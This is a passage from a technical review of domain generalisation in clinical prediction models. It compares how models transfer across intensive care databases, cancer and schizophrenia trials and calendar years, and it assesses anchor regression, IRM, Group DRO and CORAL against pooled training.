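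The Base model's predictions of readmission were close to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have different criteria for readmitting patients. The recorded readmission rate was 10 percent in the Midwest but 29 percent in the West, so a model trained on every region except the Midwest could have reduced its loss by learning to recognise western hospitals, which would not help it in the Midwest. Wu and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

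*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* repeats the readmission comparison on the same region, using only diagnosis and treatment codes. The oracle again had a large lead, but SLDG no longer beat another method, ManyDG. SLDG's AUPRC was 0.186 to ManyDG's 0.150 in the earlier comparison, and 0.167 to 0.175 in this one. The evidence for the shift is therefore stronger than the evidence that SLDG helps. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between oracle and base models in eICU, for predicting diagnoses and heart failure with the West or Midwest held out.

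### Harmonised data, small samples and a stable task

Spathis and Hyland offer several explanations for finding no out-of-distribution environment, one of which is harmonisation. All the hospitals belonged to the same telehealth programme, and the makers of the database processed the records into a common format. This could have removed differences in units, naming and recording between the hospitals' own systems. If so, their result applies to eICU as a benchmark and not to hospitals in general. But harmonisation can't have removed every harmful difference, since Wu and colleagues found a large performance drop under distribution shift in the same database.

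Spathis and Hyland also mention sampling. The database contains only a sample of each hospital's stays, and they reduced it further by keeping only first stays and patients who were alive after 48 hours. Random sampling leaves a shift in place but makes it harder to detect. Excluding patients who died within 48 hours may also reduce the differences between hospitals.

Their remaining explanation is the task. The chance of dying given a patient's vital signs may not change much between hospitals, because it depends more on physiology than on how a hospital is run. Wu and colleagues' results support this, since the oracle's lead was more than four times as large for readmission as for death with the same region, inputs and type of network.

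However, AUROC can only show that the ranking of patients is stable. The calibration errors that Johnson and colleagues found are partly due to chance, but they suggest that patients with the same readings may have a higher risk at one hospital than at another.

The ranking does not always transfer well either. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, mortality models lost at least 0.06 in AUROC when moved in either direction between two separately collected intensive care datasets. A difference in difficulty between the datasets would have lowered the score in one direction and raised it in the other, so the shift probably caused most of this loss. Shifts can therefore harm mortality prediction, which makes it more likely that harmonisation, or the similarity of hospitals in one programme, contributed to the result in eICU. Spathis and Hyland plan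 to repeat their search with length of stay, which depends more on how a hospital operates.

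## Separate databases, countries, trials and years as environments

Databases that different institutions built separately differ from each other in many more ways than the hospitals within eICU do. Researchers have also treated clinical trials and calendar years as environments, with mixed results.

### Four intensive care databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues combined eICU with MIMIC-IV from Boston, AUMCdb from Amsterdam and HiRID from Switzerland, which gave them 311,400 stays after exclusions. Their networks predicted death in intensive care once per stay, and predicted every hour whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within six hours. The patient populations were quite different. In Amsterdam 72 percent of admissions were surgical, while in eICU 79 percent were medical, and kidney injury occurred in 19 percent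 of stays in Amsterdam but 42 percent in Boston.

They trained ERM models on three databases and tested them on the fourth. The table compares these models with local models, which were trained on the test database itself. It shows the databases where local models had the lowest and highest AUROC.

| Outcome | Test database | Trained on the other three | Trained locally | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
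| Death | HiRID | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.051 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.028 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.143 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.030 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.029 |

The local model did better in every row, although the smaller differences are approximate because the paper's abstract and results give local scores that differ by up to 0.02. The amount of data can't explain the pattern. For predicting death, HiRID had 12,859 stays and the other three databases had about 176,000. For sepsis in eICU, the local and external data were almost the same size (124,000 and 115,000 stays). So eICU as a whole seems to differ from the other three databases in a way that lowers performance, although no single eICU hospital clearly stood out.

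When Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on only one database, the losses were sometimes larger. AUROC for kidney injury fell by 0.210 when they moved a model from Amsterdam to eICU. One of their sepsis results is a real example of the hypothetical hospital E. A model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 in Boston, so it seemed to transfer without loss. But a model trained in Boston scored 0.824 in Boston, so the eICU model was 0.055 below what was achievable. For this reason, they recommend reporting an oracle model's score if the external sample is large enough.

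Models trained on several pooled databases often overestimated risks, but their AUROC was usually about the same as that of the best single-source model. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that this explains the earlier results in eICU, because with so many hospitals in the training data, almost any held-out hospital will resemble at least one of them.

None of the five environment-aware methods consistently beat ERM. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, recovering half of the performance lost to the shift, but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU. Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. At the lenient significance threshold of p < 0.1, about three of the sixty comparisons across the five methods would significantly favour a method over ERM by chance.

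### Nine databases on three continents

Londschien and colleagues used these four databases and five more:

| Database | Origin | Years | Patients | Named in advance as out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | United States | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | no |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston | 2008–2022 | 65,204 | no |
| MIMIC-III (older part) | Boston | 2001–2008 | 27,337 | no |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | no |
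| SICdb | Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 21,403 | no |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 19,993 | no |
| NWICU | Chicago area | 2020–2022 | 22,969 | yes |
| PICdb | Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 12,565 | yes |
| Zigong | Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | yes |

They list four possible sources of shift. The hospitals used different hardware and software, and the Boston hospital changed its own record system in 2008. Policies differed, for example on how readily doctors prescribe certain drugs or how often they order blood tests. The databases also cover different patients. PICdb covers children, and Zigong includes only patients with a suspected infection. Finally, some variables are scarce in some databases. NWICU has sparser data than most of the others, and PICdb and Zigong contain very few readings of mean arterial pressure.

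Londschien and colleagues called NWICU, PICdb and Zigong "truly out-of-distribution" because of their patients and missing variables, not because a model had done badly on them. This avoids the selection problem that affected the search in eICU. In the main experiments, they never trained on these three databases. They tested a model on each of the six core databases after training it on the other five.

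The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, lactate levels 4 hours ahead and creatinine levels 24 hours ahead. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. For the first two outcomes, part of the shift comes from differences in how the databases' labels were defined. Patients normally counted as free of circulatory failure only if they had a normal blood pressure reading, but in PICdb and Zigong, patients with a missing reading could also count. Londschien and colleagues made a similar exception for urine output in all three distant databases. As with the Spanish labels in PadChest, a model can't learn such a convention from other sites. The lactate and creatinine tasks avoid this problem because they use measured values.

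### Measuring distance in patients

To measure how far a database is from the others, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients it takes to match a model trained elsewhere:

1. Train a model on the external databases and measure its error on the target's test patients.
2. Draw 25, 35, 50 and increasingly more patients from the target's training data, and train a local model on each sample.
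3. Repeat this with 20 random draws and take the median error for each sample size.
4. Find the sample size at which the local model's median error equals the external model's error.

A low number means that the external data are of little use for the target, so the target differs greatly from them. Both models are tested on the same patients, so a difficult database doesn't automatically get a low number.

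A simple formula shows how this number relates to the shift cost. Suppose a local model trained on n patients has error σ² + c/n, where σ² is the error that would remain with unlimited data and c reflects how much data the task requires. If the external model has error σ² + s, the two are equal when

n = c / s

Halving the external model's excess error s doubles the equivalent number of patients. This number also depends on c, so a task that takes few patients to learn gives a low number even when the shift is mild. Comparing databases on one task is therefore safer than comparing tasks.

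For predicting creatinine in PICdb, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match models trained on the six core databases. This is plausible because children have much less creatinine in their blood, and the typical value in PICdb is a little over half that in the core databases. For most of the core databases, the external data matched the value of roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The exception was SICdb, from Salzburg, which was about as distant as NWICU, from Chicago. By this measure, both were further from the rest than the Amsterdam database was, so geography is a poor guide to how much databases differ.

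The same curves show what a hospital should do with external data as its own data accumulate. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Domain generalisation.** With very few local patients, it is best to use the external model as it is and not even adjust its settings to local data.
- **Domain adaptation.** With more patients, it is best to refit the external model. For a linear model, this means fitting the local data with a penalty for moving away from the external coefficients. For a model made of decision trees, they keep the questions that each tree asks and update only the values it predicts.
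- **Data-rich.** With enough patients, a local model does best and external data add nothing.

Most core databases reached the data-rich regime at around 10,000 to 50,000 patients. The upper end is uncertain because Londschien and colleagues extrapolated the fitted curves for databases with too few patients. Only the first regime matches the problem that domain generalisation methods address. Londschien and colleagues describe the performance of external models as rather poor and think data from even a few local patients would be highly beneficial.

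Measuring distance in patients also showed that the database with the largest error isn't always the one with the largest shift. The theory behind their method assumes that the irreducible error, σ² in the formula above, is the same everywhere. If it were, the most shifted site would also have the largest error. But errors varied much more between databases than changes in the training method could explain, even for models trained and tested on the same database. Ranking held-out sites by raw error would therefore mix up distance and difficulty, as the search in eICU did.

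### How anchor regression works

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a way to use differences between training environments to prepare a model for larger ones. When the environments are databases, the method chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) nₑ r̄ₑ² ]

where the inner sum runs over the nₑ examples in database e, and r̄ₑ is the mean residual there, meaning the average of outcome minus prediction. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high in one database and too low in another. Unlike the VREx penalty, this one hardly reacts when one database is simply harder than another, because random errors largely cancel in the mean residual.

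The hope is that a model with similar mean residuals everywhere relies less on relations that depend on local practice. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is associated with higher mortality, but the strength of this association depends on the hospital's treatment policy.

An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows the trade-off. We can read it as two hospitals with a hidden variable H, such as severity of illness, that affects both the input X and the outcome Y:

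X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

A is +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. H and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts Y as bX. The direct effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives b = 1.67, because a high X also suggests a high H. Minimising the anchor objective gives b = (4 + γ) / (2 + γ), which moves towards 1 as γ grows. At a new hospital where X is shifted by t instead of ±1, the expected squared error is

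(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

| Model | b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Direct effect only (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares is best if the new hospital is not shifted, and using only the direct effect is best if the shift is very large. For shifts in between, anchor regression does better than both. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models of this kind, the anchor objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. With γ = 5, that covers shifts up to 2.24 here. The guarantee holds only for shifts in the same directions as those between the training environments. It also assumes that shifts add to the variables without changing how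 one variable affects another, so it wouldn't cover a marker whose meaning reverses.

### Small gains and a penalty that is hard to choose

Londschien and colleagues applied the method to linear models and extended it to boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The guarantee doesn't hold for boosted trees. When they were used to predict creatinine, the penalty reduced squared error by about 1 percent on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3 percent on PICdb. With linear models, it reduced the error by 1 to 3 percent on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb.

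Small gains like these can greatly increase the number of local patients needed to match an external model. Suppose the external model's error is 2 percent above the best achievable. Lowering its error by 1 percent would roughly halve the excess, so a locally trained model would need about twice as many patients to match it. Londschien and colleagues found improvements of about this size for boosted trees on MIMIC-III and for linear models on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. On PICdb, the 3 percent gain had less effect on the number of patients needed, because the external model's error was still far above the best achievable with local data. They conclude that the penalty helps most on the most distant databases. This is clearer from the percentage gains than from the patient numbers, by which PICdb benefited relatively little.

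The figures above show the gains possible with a good choice of γ for each target. A developer without outcomes from the target can choose γ by *leave-one-environment-out cross-validation*, which holds out each training database in turn, trains on the others, and picks the γ with the lowest average error on the held-out databases. This typically chose a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too low for the distant ones.

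In the two-hospital example, the best γ for a hospital with shift t is t². A validation hospital shifted as much as the training hospitals has t = 1, so validating on it favours γ = 1, but for a hospital with t = 4 the best γ is 16. Validation on databases similar to the training ones can't show that the next database will be shifted much more.

Choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error doesn't solve this, since the worst error may come from the hardest database rather than the most shifted one. Knowing the expected size of the shift isn't enough to set γ either, because in the linear models the best γ fell about tenfold when Londschien and colleagues made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger.

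They also replaced the database label in the penalty with other variables, such as diagnosis codes or even the patient's ID. Linear models could still get better at predicting lactate in SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. So some of the benefit may not depend on knowing which database a patient came from.

### Cancer trials and routine records

Clinical trials also differ widely from routine care, because trials select their patients and control their treatment. Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, used five variables, such as age and laboratory results, to predict how long patients with lymphoma or lung cancer would survive. They report the C-index, the counterpart of AUROC for survival times, which measures how often a model correctly ranks two patients by who dies first. ERM here means the better of two standard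 survival models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test patients | ERM | Target-only oracle | Best domain generalisation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma trial | routine records | 733 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Squamous lung cancer | non-squamous lung cancer | 107 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Some lung cancer treatments | other treatments | 254 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Lymphoma, up to age 60 | over 60 | 191 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
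| Lymphoma, low or medium risk | high risk | 151 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the trial and the routine records differed in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) by Pfisterer and colleagues' measures, but the oracle gained nothing. The results suggest an appreciable loss from the shift only for the two types of lung cancer, and even that is uncertain because the oracle trained on part of a sample of 107 patients and its score had a standard deviation of 0.07. In the last two rows, the oracle did worse than ERM, probably because it had too little data, and Pfisterer and colleagues warn against treating such an oracle as an upper limit.

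The last column shows the best method, picked after the results were known. Choosing the method by its performance on data from the training environments lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 for the lung cancer types but left it at 0.66 for the treatments.

### Do predictions transfer between schizophrenia trials?

Trials of similar drugs for the same illness should be a favourable case for transfer. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested this with five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used 217 predictors to forecast whether each of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

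| Tested on | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues conclude that such models depend heavily on context. But two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 happened within the trials, so it comes from overfitting, not a shift. Differences in difficulty between trials can't explain the remaining 0.06, because each trial served as the test trial equally often. That 0.06 may still be exaggerated, because Chekroud and colleagues picked the best of 400 settings using the same patients that gave the within-trial score of 0.60, which makes that score somewhat too high.

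Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that the models simply had too many predictors. They pooled 18 trials and split the patients at random, which removes any shift between trials. With 33 predictors, the same type of model scored 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random noise, its score fell to 0.54, the same score Chekroud and colleagues found across trials.

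Useless predictors can therefore produce scores this low without any shift. But they don't explain why the models of Chekroud and colleagues did better within a trial than across trials, because the within-trial models used the same predictors and fewer patients. Something else must explain that gap, such as the choice of settings or a real shift.

In a second, more direct analysis, Hieronymus and colleagues held out each of the 18 trials in turn and compared the score with the range expected from random splits of the same size, much like the null distribution that Spathis and Hyland suggested for hospitals. Sixteen of the 18 scores fell within the 95 percent range. If the trials were independent, two or more would fall outside it by chance 23 percent of the time, so this is little evidence of a shift. But their best models averaged only 0.63 on random splits, so performance had little room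 to fall.

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports successful transfer between 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 0.62 to 0.69 within each group and 0.64 to 0.66 when models were trained on one group and tested on the other.

### Years as environments

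A hospital that trains a model on old records faces a shift over time even if it never uses the model elsewhere. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, measured how often this matters, using claims from patients mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on that year and one on the year before, then tested both on new data from the later year. The difference between the two scores is the shift cost, measured between years instead of sites.

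Ji and colleagues counted a shift only if the newer model was significantly better and led by more than 0.01. This was true for 9.7 percent of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year. They chose the outcomes for being common, not for showing a drop, so this percentage is a better estimate of how often shifts matter than a benchmark can give. The comparison covers a gap of only one year, so older models may do worse.

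They also report that 93.0 percent of the combinations had some group of patients for whom the older model was worse. This figure is much harder to interpret, because their algorithm searches for patients on whom the older model has the higher loss and may use the outcome to define the group. If the newer model predicts slightly higher risks, for example, it will look better among patients who went on to have the outcome. The algorithm could therefore find such a group even if the two models differed only by chance.

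Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of shifts over time that includes MIMIC-IV. They grouped admissions into three-year periods, trained models on 2008–2013 and tested them on later years. The models predicted death in hospital and readmission within 15 days from diagnosis and treatment codes. Across the benchmark's five datasets, performance dropped by an average of 20 percent, and versions of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO adapted for shifts over time did not substantially improve on ERM.

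As in WILDS, the drop is weak evidence of how common harmful shifts are, because Yao and colleagues only included datasets with a large drop, and some of it may come from a difference in difficulty. In MIMIC-IV, a change in coding could also have contributed, since American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, during the test period.

The effect of a new time period also depends on the task, according to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. The paper cites a widely used sepsis model, built on data from 2013 to 2015, that performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms at a Michigan hospital in 2018 and 2019. Both the period and the hospital were new, so this case can't separate their effects.

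### Which splits had a shift cost

Performance drops most clearly where institutions selected different patients or recorded data differently. For example, PICdb covers children, the Camelyon17 hospitals stain their slides differently, and PadChest has labels from another language. Neither geographic distance nor a measurable difference in the data separates harmful splits from harmless ones. The lymphoma trial differed from routine records in every respect that Pfisterer and colleagues measured, but the model transferred without losing performance.

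The loss in AUROC also depends on the outcome being predicted. HiRID's loss was almost three times as large for kidney injury as for death. Doctors diagnose kidney injury partly from urine output and blood tests, so how often it is recorded depends on what a hospital measures. But Amsterdam's loss for kidney injury was only 0.029, about the same as Boston's for death, so a larger loss for kidney injury isn't a general rule.

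Another likely factor is whether the training data include a site that resembles the new one. For the two types of lung cancer, Pfisterer and colleagues removed trials from the training data two at a time. ERM's C-index fell from 0.63 to 0.56 as the remaining trials became less similar to the test trial, although some of the drop may come from having fewer patients. The eICU results fit this explanation, since models trained on a single hospital lost more performance at other hospitals than models trained on many.

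Either diverse training data or harmonised records could explain why a model trained on pooled eICU hospitals loses little performance on unseen ones, and existing studies can't separate the two explanations. One could test this by training on progressively fewer eICU hospitals while keeping the number of patients fixed. If performance on unseen hospitals fell relative to performance on the training hospitals, the diversity of the training data would have been masking the differences between hospitals. If it didn't, the hospitals' records would probably be too similar for the split to test domain generalisation.

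## Whether knowing the environment labels improves on pooled training

Local data would have recovered part of the performance lost on PadChest, HiRID and the FMoW satellite images. A developer without local data can still use the environment labels in the training data, but each method that uses them helps only under certain conditions.

### What each method does with the labels

*Group DRO* minimises the highest risk in any training environment:

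minimise maxₑ Rᵉ(f)

The risk on a mixture of the training environments is an average of their separate risks, so it can't exceed the highest one. Group DRO, which minimises that highest risk, therefore protects against a new site that resembles the old ones mixed in different proportions. It can beat ERM if ERM fits one environment poorly, perhaps a small one, and the new site resembles that environment. If an environment has the highest loss only because its patients are hard to predict, Group DRO gives it extra weight with no benefit.

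*IRM* splits the model into a part Φ that computes features and a final classifier β that turns them into a prediction. It minimises the average risk under the constraint that β is the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice IRM minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ, β) + λ ‖∇β Rᵉ(Φ, β)‖² ]

The gradient ∇β Rᵉ measures how a small change in β would affect the loss in environment e, and it is zero if β is already the best classifier there. For IRM to beat ERM, some features must have the same relation to the outcome at every site, including the new one, and must predict the outcome reasonably well. The spurious features' relation to the outcome must also vary across the training environments, or IRM can't detect them. If sites differ only in P(X) and the network can represent P(Y|X), ERM already meets IRM's constraint, so IRM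 doesn't improve on it.

*CORAL* adds a penalty for differences in the features themselves:

average training loss + λ Σ ( ‖mₑ − mₑ′‖² + ‖Cₑ − Cₑ′‖² ), over all pairs of environments e and e′

where mₑ is the mean of the features in environment e and Cₑ their covariance matrix. This helps if sites differ in things that are irrelevant to the outcome, such as the colour of a stain. It can do harm if the outcome is more common at some sites. In the eICU experiment, deaths were more common in the West than in the Midwest, so any feature that predicted death well would have a different mean in the two regions, and CORAL would penalise it.

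In Colored MNIST, with the reversed environment as the test set, IRM is the only one of these methods that excludes the colour. Group DRO selects a model that uses only the colour, because that model is right 80 percent of the time even in its worse training environment, against 75 percent for one that uses the digit. CORAL's penalty doesn't exclude the colour because about half of the images are red in both training environments, which gives the colour the same mean and variance. IRM's penalty excludes it because the best predicted probability for a red image is 80 percent in one environment and 90 percent in the other.

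### DomainBed in 2020

DomainBed was the first large study to compare these methods with ERM under the same conditions. Earlier papers had used different networks and ways of choosing settings, and some may have used the test data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran ERM and eight other methods on all seven datasets. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

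They also compared three rules for choosing the final model, each with its own assumption about the test environment. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Data used to choose the model | Assumption | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | test images are similar to training images | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
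| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | all environments come from one meta-distribution | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Labelled images from the test environment | a developer has such images | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2 percent, against 61.2 for Group DRO, 58.5 for ERM and 57.6 for CORAL. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM. Under the first rule, IRM had no advantage on Colored MNIST (51.8 against 52.0 for ERM), because models that use colour score well on validation images from the training environments.

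These results provide little evidence about hospitals. Only Terra Incognita, whose environments are camera traps, resembles a site split. ERM scored 47.2 there under the first rule, and the other three methods scored between 46.4 and 47.9. In the other datasets, the environments include rotation angles and picture styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and suggest images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

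### Results where the shift has a cost

WILDS provides a better test, because ERM's performance clearly drops on its splits and Koh and colleagues traced much of the drop to the shift. They trained CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the same splits and chose the settings on separate held-out environments.

| Dataset | Test data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
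| iWildCam | new camera traps | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| GlobalWheat | new continents | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FMoW | later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CivilComments | worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

On the first five datasets, the only improvement over ERM is CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 scores vary by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so they don't establish that Group DRO or IRM is worse than ERM, but they show no sign of a benefit. None of the three methods recovered any of the performance lost to the shift on FMoW or PovertyMap.

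CivilComments is the exception. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the environments are the demographic groups they mention. ERM classifies 92.2 percent of comments correctly overall but only 56.0 percent in the worst group. This suits Group DRO, because every test group also appears in training and the labels identify the group on which ERM fails. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to an implementation detail that makes training draw comments from the minority group more often. The labels help here by correcting an imbalance, so the result doesn't show that any of the methods can generalise to an unseen environment.

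The hospital results are also mixed. On pneumonia in PadChest, CORAL recovered about a third of the oracle's lead over ERM, but five of the other six methods gained almost nothing or did worse. VREx improved results in HiRID but worsened them in eICU. Anchor regression reduced errors by only a few percent.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tabular tasks, ten of which have several training environments. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The methods that use environment labels tended to shrink the performance drop between the training environments and the new one only by lowering accuracy in the training environments. A model that scores 85 percent at the old hospitals and 80 percent at the new one has a smaller drop than a model that scores 90 and 80, but it is no more accurate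 at the new hospital.

Two features of TableShift limit what it shows about environment labels. The environment-aware methods trained neural networks, so comparing them with boosted trees mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the model type. TableShift also measures each drop from the model's accuracy on new data from the training domains, not from the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain. When Gardner and colleagues held out a geographic region, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for income, 2.4 for food stamps and 2.6 for voting (standard error 1.6). When they held out schools, accuracy in predicting whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly fell by 34.5 points. Across tasks, the size of the drop correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common the outcome was. Some of these drops may therefore occur because the test domain is harder to predict, and environment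 labels can't reduce that difficulty.

### Too few environments, or environments too alike

ERM may perform well because data from a few hospitals can't show which features are stable. Suppose two measurements depend on local practice. The table gives their averages among patients with a disease. Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the random variation is the same everywhere.

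| Hospital | First measurement | Second measurement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| G (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| H (possible third training hospital) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New hospital | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each measurement alone has a different relation to the disease at F and G, so IRM would penalise a model that used only one. But the sum of the two predicts the disease equally well at both hospitals, so it looks stable, even though a model that relied on it would be wrong for most patients at the new hospital. Adding hospital H would expose the problem, because no combination of the two measurements is equally predictive at F, G and H.

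Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of site-dependent features. Otherwise it relies on those features, even with unlimited data from each environment, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

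Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for non-linear models. There is always a model that nearly minimises IRM's penalised objective and behaves almost identically to the invariant predictor on the training data, but predicts the same as ERM for nearly all examples from a sufficiently different site. If the site-dependent relations are reversed there, the model's accuracy is close to zero. This proves that IRM's objective allows such a model, but not that training would find it. They derive similar results for several alternatives to IRM, including VREx.

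Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals, probably fewer than the number of ways in which slides can vary. But iWildCam has hundreds of cameras, and IRM still scored only half as high as ERM on it. Having too few environments therefore can't be the only problem unless photographs vary between cameras in hundreds of ways, which is possible but has not been measured.

More patients don't compensate for a lack of hospitals. In Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), *Finding lost DG*, an upper bound on the average risk in unseen environments includes the term

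3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of training environments and δ sets the confidence level. With δ = 0.05 and three hospitals, this term is 2.35. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, however many patients each hospital has. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1,700 hospitals. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic, and this one applies to ERM as well, but it shows why a benchmark with three hospitals gives a method little to learn from.

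How much the environments differ matters as well as how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a quantity γ, based on how much a spurious feature's average varies between environments among examples with the same stable features. If γ is zero, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one linear model where every spurious feature varies between environments, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving the differences between hospitals would quadruple the number of patients needed.

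In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that an algorithm identified from 20 to 100 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent in the usual set-up, where 4 of the 20 features are stable. Finding the stable features can take too much computation even when the data are sufficient to identify them. The best fast algorithm needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every combination of features, which is feasible only for small problems.

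Their results on images support the theory less clearly:

| Dataset | Version | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | low diversity (γ = 0) | 54 | 61 | – |
| Colored MNIST | high diversity (γ = 0.8) | 76 | 84 | – |
| CelebA (hair colour) | low diversity | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | high diversity | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | low diversity | 68 | 74 | 79 |
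| Waterbirds (type of bird) | high diversity | 84 | 86 | 87 |

These are accuracies in the worst group. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by almost as much when the environments were identical in this respect as when they were very different. In theory, identical environments carry no information about which feature is spurious, so something else must have caused IRM's lead. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues increased "diversity" by weakening the spurious correlation itself. This helped ERM most, which left less room for improvement from using the environment labels.

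If a method that uses environment labels ties with ERM because the training environments are too few or too similar, the tie shows that the benchmark's training sites contain too little information. The same method might beat ERM with more hospitals, or with hospitals chosen to differ.

### Labels that miss what changes

The hospital may also be the wrong environment label. A model could do worse at a new hospital because of a scanner setting, a batch of stain or a coding habit that varies as much within the training hospitals as between them. Comparing scanners, for example, might then reveal much more than comparing hospitals. There is some evidence for this. Londschien and colleagues obtained some of the benefit of anchor regression without the database label, and the SLDG method of Wu and colleagues replaces environment labels with clusters of similar patients.

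*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* provides newer evidence. In one of its datasets, the environments are three kitchens, and the task is to recognise actions, such as a cook's, from video, sound and optical flow (the movement between frames). In a second, the task is to diagnose faults in a motor from vibration and sound under four operating conditions. All methods used the same data splits and search procedure. The table gives the average accuracy over the held-out environments.

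| Model | Kitchens | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.0 | 69.9 |
| JAT | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| GMP | 64.8 | 77.5 |
| SimMMDG | 68.1 | 73.8 |
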